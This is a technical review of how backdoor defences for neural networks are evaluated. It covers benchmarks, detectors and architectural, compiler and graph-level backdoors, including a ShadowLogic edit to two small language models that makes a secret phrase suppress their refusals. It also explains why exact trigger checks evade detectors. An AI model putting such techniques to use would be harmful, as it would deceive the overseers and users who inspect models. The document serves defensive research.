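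For defences that inspect a whole model, the main score is an anomaly index. Neural Cleanse, one such defence, finds the smallest change that would make the model assign pictures from other classes to a given class, and repeats this for every class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small change. If the changes for five classes have sizes 50, 54, 46, 52 and 10, the median is 50 and the distances from it are 0, 4, 4, 2 and 40. The index is a class's distance divided by the median distance, which is 4 here, so the last class has an index of 40/4 = 10. Pang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

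Their results show how differently defences can perform once an attack changes the structure:

| Defence | Score | ESB | Other seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (averages answers over noisy copies of the picture) | Fall in ASR, percentage points | 89.1 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| Down-upsampling (shrinks and re-enlarges the picture) | Fall in ASR, percentage points | 89.9 | 0.2 to 67.8 |
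| Fine-pruning (removes rarely used neurons, then fine-tunes) | Fall in ASR, percentage points | 100.0 | 26.9 to 89.1 |
| NEO (covers parts of the picture to see if the answer changes) | Triggered pictures caught, at 5% false positives | 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| STRIP (mixes the picture with clean ones) | Triggered pictures caught, at 5% false positives | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.99 |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index | 0.04 | 1.66 to 3.08 |
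| TABOR (a refinement of Neural Cleanse) | Anomaly index | 0.89 | 1.89 to 3.26 |

Adding a little noise to the image defeats ESB but almost no other attack. ESB's module has to recognise its trigger precisely, so a small disturbance stops it. Even without a defence, the attack fails if the trigger is mostly transparent. At 80% transparency, its ASR was 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which is about chance level.

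Neural Cleanse does much worse on ESB than on any other attack. With an index of 0.04, the target class looked almost perfectly ordinary. The pattern it recovered was also about four times the size of the real nine-pixel trigger and did not overlap with it. Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the original network staying intact. Another probable cause is that the module barely responds to a nearly correct pattern, so Neural Cleanse, which improves its guess in small steps, can't tell which steps bring it closer.

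This is the best evidence in any of these suites about defences against structural changes, and it supports part of the case against relying on trigger inversion. The defences' successes are less informative. Fine-pruning removed ESB completely, but fine-tuning would have nothing to adjust in a detector with no trained weights. Added noise also worked, but perhaps only against this module, since another detector could tolerate some distortion.

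Pang and colleagues also measured how well five attacks survived fine-tuning on new data. After full fine-tuning, the ASR of BadNet fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, while Latent Backdoor, designed to survive fine-tuning, still had an ASR of 95.3%. They did not include ESB, the suite's only structural attack, even though structure ought to matter most in this test.

The researchers tested ESB only in its original form, but they adapted IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the weights together, to the defences. With a trigger of six by six pixels, the adapted version cut STRIP's detection rate for triggered images by more than 0.85. They concluded that adaptive attackers could get past most existing defences. ESB's poor performance against noise is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who expects the defender to add noise.

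### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The NeurIPS competition took place in 2022, although the Turing survey dates it to 2020. Its organisers asked whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights. They trained 8,000 networks for it, and 70 teams made 1,210 submissions.

The main track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, which the organisers divided equally into training, validation and test sets. Entrants built a detector from the labelled training networks and used it to score the unlabelled ones. They could use clean images but never saw a triggered one, and they had to promise not to train extra backdoored networks. The organisers scored the detectors by AUC. In two other tracks, which used only backdoored networks, entrants had to name the target class or draw the trigger's outline.

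The networks used a few fixed architectures, which depended on the images they classified. The organisers planted two kinds of trigger, a small patch and a faint pattern over the whole image. To make the backdoors hard to detect, they fine-tuned clean networks with a penalty for differing from clean ones.

The best existing detector reached an AUC of only 0.737. The winning entry scored 0.9998 using statistics of each layer's weights, much like the weight analysis in TrojAI. This method worked well on all the networks in the competition except the vision transformers, so the team must have needed another method for those. In a final round, two teams scored a perfect 1.0 on 1,000 new networks made with one of the best hiding methods from another track. One of these teams also read the weights directly.

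Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they call good news for defenders. Their evidence is strong in the setting they tested, because the attackers were trying to leave no mark. It doesn't extend to architectural backdoors, which can leave the weights unchanged.

In the track for attackers, entrants received 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class, and had to submit networks with an ASR above 97%. Their score was the highest AUC that any of three standard detectors achieved, and lower was better. The organisers supplied the network design, so entrants competed only on how to train it. Without that restriction, they could have taken a clean network and added a branch that responded only to the exact trigger. All three detectors test a network's behaviour, which would have matched a clean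 network's unless a detector happened to try the trigger.

The scoring was also flawed because lower was always better, which gave entrants an incentive to push a detector's AUC below 0.5. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUC of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the standard attacks after allowing for this. A benchmark that rewards evasion should measure how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction.

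### BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM (2024) is a benchmark for backdoors in large language models. According to Childress and colleagues, it includes prompt and fine-tuning attacks but no structural attacks, and it comes with open-source evaluation scripts. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A prompt attack changes neither the weights nor the graph, and hides the trigger's meaning in text that the model reads along with the user's question.

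The survey's entry for TrojanZoo in the same table is wrong on this point, so its "None" for BackdoorLLM is weaker evidence than a check of the attack list would be. However, the description of the attacks is consistent with "None".

### What the software would need

Childress and colleagues recommend adding structural attacks to existing suites such as BackdoorBench, which would let researchers reuse dozens of defences. They name two obstacles, the need for new scripts to generate the models and the licences on some compilers' internal formats. A harder problem is that these suites mostly treat the network's design as fixed. TrojanZoo is also hard to extend to new kinds of data, according to Yu (2024), who introduces a benchmark for images, text and audio.

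In BackdoorBench, an attack receives clean images and, if it controls training, a network architecture. It returns either poisoned images or a trained model and its trigger. An architectural attack would also have to return a new architecture. This is feasible, since TrojanZoo handles one such attack, ESB, through the same interface as its other attacks.

Programs often save only a model's weights and rebuild the network from its standard code when someone loads it. This would remove a backdoor branch that has no weights, and the benchmark would then test a clean model labelled as backdoored. Saving the whole graph, for instance as an ONNX file, avoids this. But many defences need the model in the framework that trained it, because they retrain it or trace how its output responds to small changes. A benchmark would probably have to store both versions and check that the trigger works in each.

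The defences would need changes too, depending on where they look:

- Defences that use only inputs and outputs, such as STRIP, could run as they are.
- Trigger inversion could run, but a branch that makes a strict yes-or-no check gives it no gradual response to follow.
- Defences that examine activations usually read one chosen layer of the standard network. A branch that joins at the output, like ESB's module, leaves that layer looking normal even when the trigger is present.
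- Detectors that join statistics from every layer into one list expect the same layers each time. A branch without weights adds nothing to the list, and a branch with weights makes it the wrong length.

Some of these defences would crash or have nothing to work on, which is different from wrongly classifying a model as clean. Pang and colleagues ran into this problem with ESB, for which one of their five model-inspection defences has no result. They describe most of the five as "either ineffective or inapplicable". A benchmark should report the two outcomes separately, because a user can replace a tool that fails to run but may trust one that gives a wrong answer.

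The suites also lack the defence best suited to these attacks, which is to check the model against its specification. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker who modifies the architecture is easier to catch this way, but none of their 14 defences does it. BackdoorBench gives defences at most the suspect model, some clean images and the poisoned dataset. It does not provide a trusted copy of the intended design, which would be simple to add.

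But that check would be too easy with the present model collections. If every clean PreAct-ResNet18 in the suite had the same graph, a program could find all the backdoored ones by counting nodes. The suite would also need clean models with harmless structural differences, such as those found between published versions of the same network or introduced by compilers.

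## How defence papers test their methods, and what happens when they are re-tested

BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo put many defences through the same tests. But most researchers who propose a new defence choose their own datasets, networks, attacks and scores, so two papers can report the same detection rate for problems of very different difficulty. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, examined 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and then re-tested 16 of the defences.

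### What the 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues collected the 181 backdoor-defence papers from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. They added STRIP and fine-pruning, which appeared elsewhere, because researchers often use them for comparison. The review otherwise leaves out journals and smaller conferences.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion that 73% of defences used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10 can't be right, because the review also found that most papers used three datasets.

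The review also contradicts itself on adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the backdoor with it in mind. Its introduction says researchers "almost never" test against them, but by its own count about 58% of papers consider them (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is more reliable, though a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without testing against a strong one.

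Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run, and most don't discuss what it does to a model that has no backdoor. Researchers also report ASR more often than clean accuracy, which appears in about 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers.

Defence papers test against a narrow and rather old set of attacks. The two most common are BadNets, which stamps a small patch on training pictures, and Blended, which lays a faint pattern over them. None of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021.

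Abad and colleagues recorded the attacks used in each paper in a spreadsheet, which could show whether any of the 183 defences was tested against an architectural backdoor. They describe the file as public, but they say in a footnote that they will release their code only after the paper is accepted, and the paper doesn't list the attacks used to test each defence. Their definitions suggest that few or none of the tests used architectural backdoors. They describe backdoor attacks as "training-time attacks" and sort defences by whether they examine a model's inputs, its internal features or its parameters. A defence that inspected the computational graph would fit none of these groups.

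### Re-testing 16 defences

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus). All five attacks poison the training data, so none is architectural. The team ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the successful ones took over 170 days of computing time.

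Good results on MNIST often didn't carry over to harder datasets. The two best defences on MNIST were NAD, which fine-tunes the model guided by a second network, and PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor during training. They cut ASR to about 10–18% and kept accuracy at 92–99%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB failed to finish within ten hours. Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, worked well at that scale. It cut ASR to 1% or less and kept accuracy at roughly 66–80%.

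These experiments also show why ASR means little without clean accuracy. When the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the ImageNet-1K training data, a defence called I-BAU lowered ASR to 0.1%, but it did so by ruining the model, whose clean accuracy was only 2.1%.

Some defences did similar damage when there was no backdoor to remove. This table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained on clean data:

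| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 69.4 |
| BadExpert | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| ABL | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 70.9 |
| AIBD | 3.6 | did not finish |

The averages leave out failed runs, so only large differences from the top row are meaningful. Metasift, the only method that succeeded on ImageNet-1K, made clean CIFAR-100 models almost useless. BadExpert did no visible harm but gave little protection, leaving an ASR of 67% to 99% on CIFAR-100, depending on how much of the data the attacker had poisoned.

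Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and accept that this probably made some look worse than they are. But a user with one suspicious model has no labelled examples to tune on, so the results with default settings may be close to what that user would get.

The re-tests were less varied than the number of attacks suggests, because two of the five attacks barely worked on two of the three datasets, even with no defence in place. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor's attack success rate was below 0.1% and Narcissus's was below 2%. On MNIST, neither reached 6%. These weak attacks don't explain the defences' poor results on ImageNet-1K, because the defences faced fewer working attacks there.

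Chance also affected the results. The researchers repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Results from a single run could therefore make a defence look better or worse than it usually is.

### Data-free detectors on pre-trained models

Some detectors are data-free, meaning they need the suspect model but no clean samples. This suits someone who has downloaded a model and knows little about how its developer trained it. Many such models are pre-trained on a large general dataset so that others can adapt them to their own tasks.

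*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study from the German security research centre CISPA, tested data-free detectors on more than 30,000 models. The existing methods failed on most of the pre-trained models. The researchers improved those methods but still found serious weaknesses. They also built a new detector that uses convergence speed, roughly how fast an optimisation settles. It outperformed the existing methods, but they conclude that detection needs further work.

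The benchmark covers "common backdoor attacks", and architectural backdoors are hardly common. It is relevant here mainly because the detectors had strong published results before anyone tested them at scale on the kind of model people often download.

### DFBScanner and the final layer

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DFBScanner, a data-free detector that examines only the weights of a classifier's final layer. It takes about a millisecond per model, whereas Neural Cleanse, which works class by class, needed more than 24 hours for a model with 200 classes.

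The final layer turns the features that the rest of the network has computed into one score per class. For class i, the score is

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i,

where f(x) is the list of features, w_i is the list of weights for that class, and b_i is a constant called the bias. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". An attacker who wants the trigger to produce "dog" has to make up a gap of 5. If the trigger changes the features by δ, the gap between the two scores shifts by

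(w_dog − w_cat) · δ.

Training on poisoned data can widen this shift by aligning the "dog" weights with δ, or it can raise the "dog" bias. Either change can make the target class stand out from the others. An earlier detector used only each class's average weight, but Yu and colleagues found that the signs of a backdoor vary with the network and attack. DFBScanner therefore uses 62 measures, such as the size and spread of each class's weights. It combines a selection of them into a score for each class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models.

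DFBScanner's headline figure of over 97% is a true positive rate, not overall accuracy. In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner flagged 97.17% of the backdoored models and 0.95% of the clean ones. The paper's summary presents these figures alongside a collection of more than 5,000 backdoored models, but they come from this smaller test. On 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the true positive rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false positive rate rose to 4.19%, which is 16 false alarms compared with two in the smaller test.

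More than half of the backdoored models in the larger test were traffic-sign classifiers, on which the detector does especially well. It caught about 90% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, but only 66% of those that used one small network.

The best version of DFBScanner also has separate settings for each combination of dataset and network, which Yu and colleagues chose using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. When they used only half of the attacks to choose the settings, the true positive rate fell by no more than about two percentage points on any dataset, so the detector doesn't seem to need examples of every attack in advance. In a further test, they used no models to choose settings and instead looked for outliers in a batch containing a few backdoored models. Detection remained high, but this requires a batch of comparable models that are mostly clean.

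Yu and colleagues made most of their models with BackdoorBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that includes 20 attacks but no structural ones. Yu and colleagues usefully added attacks that edit the weights directly, including some that flip individual bits in a computer's memory, but every backdoor in their collection is still in the weights.

DFBScanner could not detect a branch added outside the final layer if the branch didn't change that layer's weights. In the construction f(x) × (1 − d(x)), the final layer computes its ordinary scores, and the added nodes then set them to zero when d(x) = 1. The cat picture still scores 8 and 3 at the final layer, and no weight had to change to close the gap between those scores. Like any detector that reads only weights, DFBScanner can't distinguish such a model from a clean model with the same weights.

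The original backdoor by Bober-Irizar and colleagues might be a partial exception, because the later layers could adjust to its faint signal, leaving some trace in the final layer. An attacker who used a precise trigger check would leave no such trace.

Yu and colleagues' detector also did worse against adaptive attackers in their own tests. When the attacker discouraged unusual values in the final layer during training, detection fell to 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on traffic signs. When the attacker trained a clean model first, then planted the backdoor in the earlier layers while keeping the final layer unchanged, detection fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.06%, so the detector barely distinguished backdoored models from clean ones.

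Keeping the final layer fixed lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and ASR by eight to nine. An architectural backdoor on a separate path need not incur these losses, because the network can train as usual. Yu and colleagues assume that the defender has access to the network's structure as well as its final layer, but DFBScanner does not check whether that structure is the expected one.

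### ArcGen and "unseen architectures"

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, try to make a backdoor detector trained on some network architectures work on others. The unseen architectures are other standard networks, such as MobileNetV2, that were not used to train the detector. All five attacks in the tests poison the training data, so none of them is an architectural backdoor.

The ArcGen detector needs only a model's outputs on a set of inputs. Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of clean and backdoored models, then used them to optimise both the inputs and a small network that classifies a model from its outputs. But a ResNet and a MobileNet give different outputs even when both are clean, so a detector can mistake a clean model with an unfamiliar architecture for a backdoored one.

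ArcGen processes the answers further to remove these differences. During training, a second network learns to predict the model's architecture from the processed answers, and ArcGen learns to make that prediction fail. Training also makes the results more similar for models with the same backdoor but different architectures. The researchers also use a step called architecture randomisation, which sets a random share of a model's weights to zero. Despite its name, it adds no operations or connections.

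They compared ArcGen with an earlier detector, MNTD, on traffic-sign classifiers with BadNets backdoors. The scores are AUCs:

| Network | Used to train the detectors? | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

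MNTD performs close to chance on all three unfamiliar networks. ArcGen does much better on two of them, but its result for the third, EfficientNetB0, would be of little practical use. On CIFAR-10, ArcGen reached 0.75 for EfficientNetB0. The full evaluation covered 16,896 models and provides a good deal of evidence that the host network matters even when the attack stays the same.

The effect also occurs with MM-BD, a detector that doesn't learn from example models. It checks whether any class's score can rise unusually far above the others. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.94 on ResNet18 and 0.45 on EfficientNetB0. Abad and colleagues found that researchers test on the ResNet family more than any other, so testing on a typical network would have made MM-BD look excellent.

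ArcGen has little chance of detecting a precise architectural backdoor, since the model's outputs would match those of the same model without the backdoor unless one of ArcGen's inputs happened to contain the trigger. Backdoors from poisoned training should be easier to detect, because the network often responds slightly to patterns that resemble the trigger, and ArcGen's optimised inputs can produce those responses.

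If an added branch did affect the answers slightly, ArcGen's training could even be a disadvantage, because it teaches the detector to ignore differences that come from the architecture, and the branch's effect would be one of them. Whether this would happen in practice is unknown, and testing it would require models with altered structures.

### Which flaws would carry over

Many of these flaws come from how researchers choose their tests, and they would also affect work on architectural backdoors. One obvious example is testing on a single family of networks. ResNets contain many shortcuts that bypass a few layers and rejoin the main path. A graph inspector that has learned to accept such shortcuts might miss a malicious branch of the same shape, and one developed on networks without them might flag every ResNet.

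The reliance on small datasets would also matter, because researchers often pair them with small networks, and an extra branch is easier to notice among a few dozen nodes than among thousands. Harder images alone need not make the backdoor harder to find, since a fixed trigger check works equally well with ten classes or 1,000.

Neglecting clean models in tests could become a bigger problem, because a structural detector that has never been exposed to the harmless differences between legitimate graphs may raise many false alarms. Tests also need to measure running time, particularly if a method has to match every node in a large graph with a reference copy.

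Adaptive attackers are at least as important. An attacker who poisons data relies on training to produce the backdoor, and the results with DFBScanner suggest that avoiding detection can weaken the attack. But an attacker who designs the added nodes directly has more control over their form and position. A graph inspector tested only on published designs could therefore fail when an attacker uses a different one.

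Other flaws arise only when an attack poisons data. An architectural attack has no poisoning ratio, and no poisoned pictures whose labels could be changed or left correct. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors for language models depend heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. Both gentler and more aggressive training than usual made backdoors harder to detect. An architectural attack avoids this problem when its trigger check is built from fixed operations, because there is no training intensity to vary.

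Results vary between runs partly because training on the same poisoned data can produce a stronger or weaker backdoor each time. Attacks that use a fixed check on a separate path would not have this source of variation. Defences that involve chance, such as retraining the model or adding random noise to its inputs, would still need repeated runs.

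## Model sets built by the researchers who devised the attacks

The shared test suites and the defence papers contain almost no architectural backdoors, so most tests on them come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Researchers who devise an attack mainly want to show that it works, so they measure attack success and clean accuracy, and sometimes retrain the network to see whether the backdoor survives. They pay much less attention to whether anyone could find it.

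### The checkerboard backdoor of 2022

Bober-Irizar and colleagues first released their paper in June 2022 and published the final version at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. They compared their backdoor with two weight backdoors, BadNets and Handcrafted. In Handcrafted, the attacker edits the weights of a trained network. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the picture.

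Their first test covered a user who runs the model as supplied. The attacker controls training in this case, so the researchers trained a network 50 times with each attack on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. Langford and colleagues later added one of their own designs to the comparison:

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| BadNets | 81.2 | 10.1 |
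| Handcrafted | 77.0 | 19.6 |
| Checkerboard backdoor (2022) | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| Exact detector, shared path (2024) | 81.4 | 10.0 |

Every attack works under these conditions. The ordinary network also loses 3.6 points when the checkerboard appears, so a drop of that size does not indicate a backdoor. The two papers report identical figures for the first four rows but name different networks, VGG-11 in the original and AlexNet in the later paper. Anyone reproducing the results would have to check the code to find out which network was used.

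In the second test, the attacker supplied a classifier of German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while the architectural backdoor kept working.

For the third test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with each attack, replaced all the weights with random values, and retrained the network to recognise celebrities' faces. The two weight backdoors disappeared. The architectural one still cut accuracy to the level of guessing, which the paper describes as an eightfold fall in one place and a tenfold fall in another. It also did some harm without the trigger. The retrained network identified one clean photograph correctly with 37% confidence, against 91% for a network with no backdoor.

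The researchers repeated the retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, with 50 runs for each attack and 50 for an ordinary network. This brought the total to 600 runs over three datasets, and the architectural backdoor survived on all three. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they connected the detector to a single output instead of a middle layer. This version classified every triggered picture as the attacker's chosen class, even after retraining from scratch.

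The researchers ran no defences. They expected two existing ones, Februus and SentiNet, to defeat the attack because both look for small patches. They also state, without reporting an experiment, that the backdoor survives fine-pruning.

### From a faint signal to an exact one

The 2022 detector responded to small areas that contain both very bright and very dark pixels. A checkerboard produces an enormous response, but ordinary pictures have sharp edges too, and these produce a small one. If h(x) is the output of a middle layer and a(x) is the detector's response, the later layers receive

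h(x) + a(x),

and a(x) is rarely exactly zero. That gives training something to offset, and the network sometimes disables the backdoor by doing so. When the trigger does appear, the effect of a large a(x) depends on whatever weights those layers have learned. In the face experiment, the network called everyone in the triggered pictures Will Smith, but the attacker had not chosen Will Smith and could not have predicted him.

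This is why the design worked only some of the time. An attacker who trains the model can discard the failures and publish the best of 50 runs. When the victim does the training, the attacker can't choose among runs, so the spread of results over the 50 retraining runs is better evidence of how well the attack would work than the best-of-50 table.

Langford and colleagues removed the uncertainty by building the detector from yes-or-no logic with no learned parameters. It outputs exactly 0 on ordinary pictures, so the later layers have nothing to offset. In the construction f(x) × (1 − d(x)), the formula ensures that the backdoor survives however training goes. Even training on triggered pictures with correct labels would not remove it, because an output fixed at zero passes no correction back to the earlier layers.

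They also measured how an inexact detector affects clean accuracy. They trained an ordinary ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the network. Exact detectors caused no loss. With an average detector error of 0.1, accuracy fell to 90.76% in one design and did not fall in two others. An attacker can therefore use a fairly inexact detector and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a drop in clean accuracy is a poor warning sign of a backdoor.

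### Twelve types on one small network

Langford and colleagues put all twelve types from their list into networks, mainly ResNet18, and trained them on CIFAR-10. Every type had an ASR of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy. Each network started from random weights with the backdoor already in place, so the experiment tested training from scratch. Unlike the 2022 team, the researchers did not reset a finished model and retrain it on different data, so their claim that the backdoors survive any amount of retraining depends on the mathematical argument.

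The paper's main advance is a detector for any pattern the attacker chooses, but every experiment uses the checkerboard again. The researchers tested their weight sandbox and asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and Bard, to look for backdoors in model code. They link to code for a sample of each type. They also link to code for six more backdoored networks, including MobileNetV2 and a Swin Transformer, which they made to test whether people can spot a backdoor by reading code. They give no attack success rates for those six.

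Childress and colleagues write in the Turing survey that Langford's team ran a more demanding experiment, resetting the weights and retraining on ImageNet, and still measured an ASR of 96.2%, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The team's February 2024 paper contains neither figure and reports no retraining on ImageNet. The 96.2% figure is therefore not usable as evidence unless someone finds another source.

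### What survival of retraining can show

Retraining from scratch tests whether a backdoor is stored in a model's weights or its structure. It replaces every weight and leaves the structure unchanged, so anything that survives was not in the weights. The BadNets and Handcrafted backdoors are certain to disappear, which mainly confirms that the reset was complete. An exact detector on a separate path is certain to survive, so retraining checks little more than whether the code matches the proof. The test is most informative for designs whose survival is in doubt, such as the faint checkerboard detector.

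Whether a backdoor survives retraining is not a measure of how hard it is to find. An attacker could label the added nodes "backdoor" in the graph and the retraining results would be the same, because survival depends on whether the detector has parts that training can change. How hard the backdoor is to find depends on how many nodes the attacker adds, where they are and what the inspector can compare them with.

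Making a backdoor survive retraining can even make it easier to find. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a trigger detector reading an inner layer consistently failed after retraining, because the layer's meaning changes each time. Their detector therefore had to read the image directly, and they point out that a defender could reject any architecture with such a link from the input towards the output. They also consider their targeted version much easier to spot, because it needs an unusual output layer.

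Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of TrojAI, reasoning that inspection finds them more easily. That may be wrong, but a retraining experiment can't determine whether it is, however many networks it includes.

### Architectures found by search

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find backdoored architectures automatically with a search method called DARTS. The search produced networks that did slightly worse on triggered pictures, but the difference was too small to matter, and fine-tuning erased it within a few passes.

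Pang and colleagues had more success by pairing their search with a trigger generator. To test persistence, they kept the generator fixed, reset the classifier and retrained it on clean data. They did the same with an ordinary ResNet18 and two architectures picked at random. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10, with the share that survived retraining worked out from them:

| Architecture | Original model (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After retraining from scratch (%) | Share of original ASR kept |
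|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 81.51 | 74.40 | 64.57 | 79% |
| ResNet18 | 59.73 | 53.87 | 31.15 | 52% |
| Random I | 53.21 | 45.81 | 39.72 | 75% |
| Random II | 47.04 | 45.16 | 45.02 | 96% |

The searched architecture was the most vulnerable at every stage, and retraining barely changed its clean accuracy (94.26% before, 94.18% after). But one of the random architectures kept a larger share of its original ASR. On CIFAR-100, the searched architecture kept 81% of its original ASR, slightly less than any of the three controls. So survival of retraining does not distinguish the backdoored network from the controls in these tests. A trigger generator trained against one copy of a network often works against another copy, whether or not anyone tampered with the design.

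The results also show that such models would be hard to label "backdoored" or "clean", because two networks that differ in one operation can fall on opposite sides of any line between the two. The researchers tried all 32 ways of choosing between two standard operations at five connections in one design. ASR ranged from 48.46% to 87.05%, and 19 of the 32 variants were less vulnerable than the ordinary ResNet18.

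Unlike the two Cambridge-led papers, this one tests standard defences. Neural Cleanse gave the target class anomaly scores between 0.62 and 0.90 on the three datasets, far below its detection threshold of 2. STRIP did no better than chance at recognising triggered pictures. Both results make sense because the attack has no single trigger that works on every picture, which is what Neural Cleanse looks for.

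Fine-pruning worked somewhat better against the searched architecture than Pang and colleagues suggest. They describe its effect as limited and smaller than its effect on ResNet18. But on ImageNet16, a set of tiny images in 120 classes, it cut the searched architecture's ASR from 55.83% to 32.57%, a larger drop than ResNet18's, which went from 42.28% to 27.59%. They do not mention releasing the models.

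### Compilers and finished files

Clifford and colleagues report that ImpNet, their compiler backdoor, had an attack success rate of 100% and no effect on clean accuracy in image and text models. Its text trigger depends on the spacing between repeated words, and a search of Wikipedia found no passage that would set it off by accident.

This attack adds the backdoor during compilation, after training. A user who retrains the model and compiles it with the same infected compiler gets the backdoor again, while a clean compiler produces a clean model. Anyone testing whether the backdoor survives retraining would therefore have to specify which compiler the user has.

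Clifford and colleagues argued that existing defences would not reliably stop the attack, but they did not test any. They accepted that random noise or JPEG compression could disable the current trigger, and they suggested running each input twice, once with slight noise, to see whether the answer changes completely. This would double the computation needed to use the model, and a sturdier trigger might defeat the check, but they did not measure either effect.

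They inspected only one model, a compiled language model. Its top-level flow looked the same as in a clean copy, and the difference was three extra function calls further down. The functions had revealing names, which an attacker who ships only the compiled file could remove. The paper mentions no set of compiled models for others to test.

Such a set would need each model both before and after compilation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a later attack meant to produce a model that handles triggered inputs correctly before compilation but gives the attacker's answer afterwards. A defence given only the original file would be testing a model that doesn't yet misbehave.

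*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes a backdoor that HiddenLayer's researchers added to the finished ONNX files of two small language models. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, the added nodes shift the model's internal activations in a fixed direction that suppresses its refusals. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took about 1.2% longer.

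The researchers give little evidence of how the models behave without the trigger. They say that ordinary answers were visually indistinguishable from those of the original models, but they report no benchmark score. They tested no defences and do not mention releasing the models. They recommend that users compute a hash of the entire graph and compare it with a public register of trusted models. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a node, so the comparison should catch the edit if the register holds the right version. It is unclear how easily an inspector could find the edit without a trusted version. The researchers say that the trigger check is disguised as an ordinary operation, but they also describe conditional nodes and expect them to show up in a comparison.

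Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic persists "even after full ImageNet retraining". Their survey appeared before this paper and cites an earlier account from HiddenLayer. Schulz and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuning, but they argue from the experiment with the security camera model that the backdoor would probably survive it.

Full retraining would probably defeat the language-model version, because the fixed direction is measured from the trained model and is meaningful only for those weights. After the weights were reset and retrained, the trigger check would still fire, but it would push the new network in an arbitrary direction. The answers might get worse, but there is no reason to expect the refusals to disappear.

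### Text, invisible triggers and vision-language models

Three more papers extend the tests to other kinds of model and trigger.

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, backdoored three text classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and a small transformer). When a chosen word appears, the added module adds heavy random noise to a layer. They report clean accuracy for each network with and without the module, which makes this one of the better-controlled sets. On an emotion dataset, BERT's clean accuracy was 92.7% without the module and 92.6% with it, and the trigger word reduced accuracy to 23.6%. On film reviews, which have only two classes, the triggered model was still right 61% of the time.

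Miah and Bi count an attack as successful when the model's answer changes at random from one run to the next, and they measured success rates between 98.5% and 100% for BERT and DistilBERT. Their module adds a little noise even when the trigger is absent, and the answers to ordinary sentences varied slightly in all of these tests. An ordinary classifier should give the same answer each time, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger could run harmless sentences repeatedly and look for changes. Miah and Bi report that the backdoor evaded BDDR, a defence based on output probabilities, and survived fine-tuning and retraining. They say that their code and data are available.

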